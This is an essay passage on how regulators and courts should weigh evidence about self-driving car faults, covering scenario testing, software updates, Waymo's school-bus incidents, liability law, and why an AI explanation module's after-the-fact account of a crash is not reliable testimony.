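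But an explanation can help testers choose which closures to include. Suppose the cars enter closed lanes only when the planner gives too much priority to another hazard nearby. Testing 30,000 closures with no other hazard would then reveal almost nothing about the fault, so the test should pair closures with stopped lorries, merging traffic and debris. If the explanation is wrong, the extra scenes waste some computer time. An explanation used this way improves the evidence for approval, which still comes from the test results.

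Software updates weaken both kinds of evidence. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week. If each were five miles long, 300 million miles would take about 120 weeks, and the software would change many times before then. A regulator therefore has to decide how much of the old version's record still applies. If engineers changed one written rule and can trace when it operates, most of the record may still apply. If they retrained a network, its behaviour could have changed in any situation, and tested explanations of the old version's decisions don't carry over either.

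Waymo's trouble with school buses shows why a regulator should count failures after a repair instead of accepting the company's account of it. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report of a car that failed to stay stopped for a bus. Texas officials then reported 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Five of them came after Waymo said it had updated its software to fix the problem, according to KSL's *Probe reports Waymo self-driving cars illegally passed school buses 19 times*. In December, Waymo stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that all the affected vehicles had the updated software. The NTSB is investigating further incidents from 12 and 14 January and has not yet determined their probable cause. The 19 incidents alone can't show whether the repair helped, because that depends on how many stopped buses the cars met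 before and after it.

The cause of a crash matters most when someone has to pay for it, but the injured person doesn't always have to prove the cause. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates people hurt in an accident caused by an insured car that was driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Any dispute about the planner is then between an insurer and a manufacturer, who can both afford experts.

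The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer that can replay a crash and show what caused it can more easily rebut that presumption than one with only a fluent summary. In the US, federal law bars the use of NTSB accident reports in civil claims for damages, so parties can't rely on the official findings.

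### Why a module's account is not testimony

After the Tempe crash, the safety driver told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet. The tablet's log showed that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes. Records from streaming services showed that a television programme had been playing on her account throughout the trip. The NTSB checked her statements against records made by other devices, and an explanation module's output needs to be checked the same way.

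Such an account could easily be wrong about the Tempe crash. Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before the impact, the car slowed from 44.6 to 43.8 mph for a right turn at the next junction, under a plan it had made 3.6 seconds before the impact. For most of the second in which the car slowed, the software had Herzberg labelled as a bicycle, so a language model given the log might well write that the car was slowing for a bicycle. That explanation would fit the label and the speed, and in court it would suggest that the car had recognised the danger and begun to respond.

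A human witness can report something that no device recorded, such as a shout or a glance. A module that writes its account after a crash can draw only on the stored data and whatever its training makes likely. A second request may produce a different account, and a leading question may produce the one the questioner wants, as happened when the video-language model described a red light that wasn't there. Unlike a human witness, the module doesn't testify under oath and can't be punished for a false account, and the company that chose its training data may be the defendant.

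Courts listen to people even though people also misremember and invent reasons, but they can test what a person says through methods such as cross-examination. These methods reveal little about a language model, which can produce equally fluent defenses of true and false explanations. Experts can instead treat the module's explanation as a hypothesis and re-simulate the scene without the supposed cause, which they cannot do with a human driver. The simulation results, rather than the explanation itself, can then be evidence of the cause.

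The module's messages before the crash are a different matter, because they may have affected what people did. If a safety driver relaxed after reading that the car had detected a cyclist, the message may help to explain her late reaction, even if it was false. The vehicle should therefore store the wording of each message and the time it appeared. Investigators should keep any answers the module gives after the crash in a separate file, so that nobody mistakes them for part of the original record.
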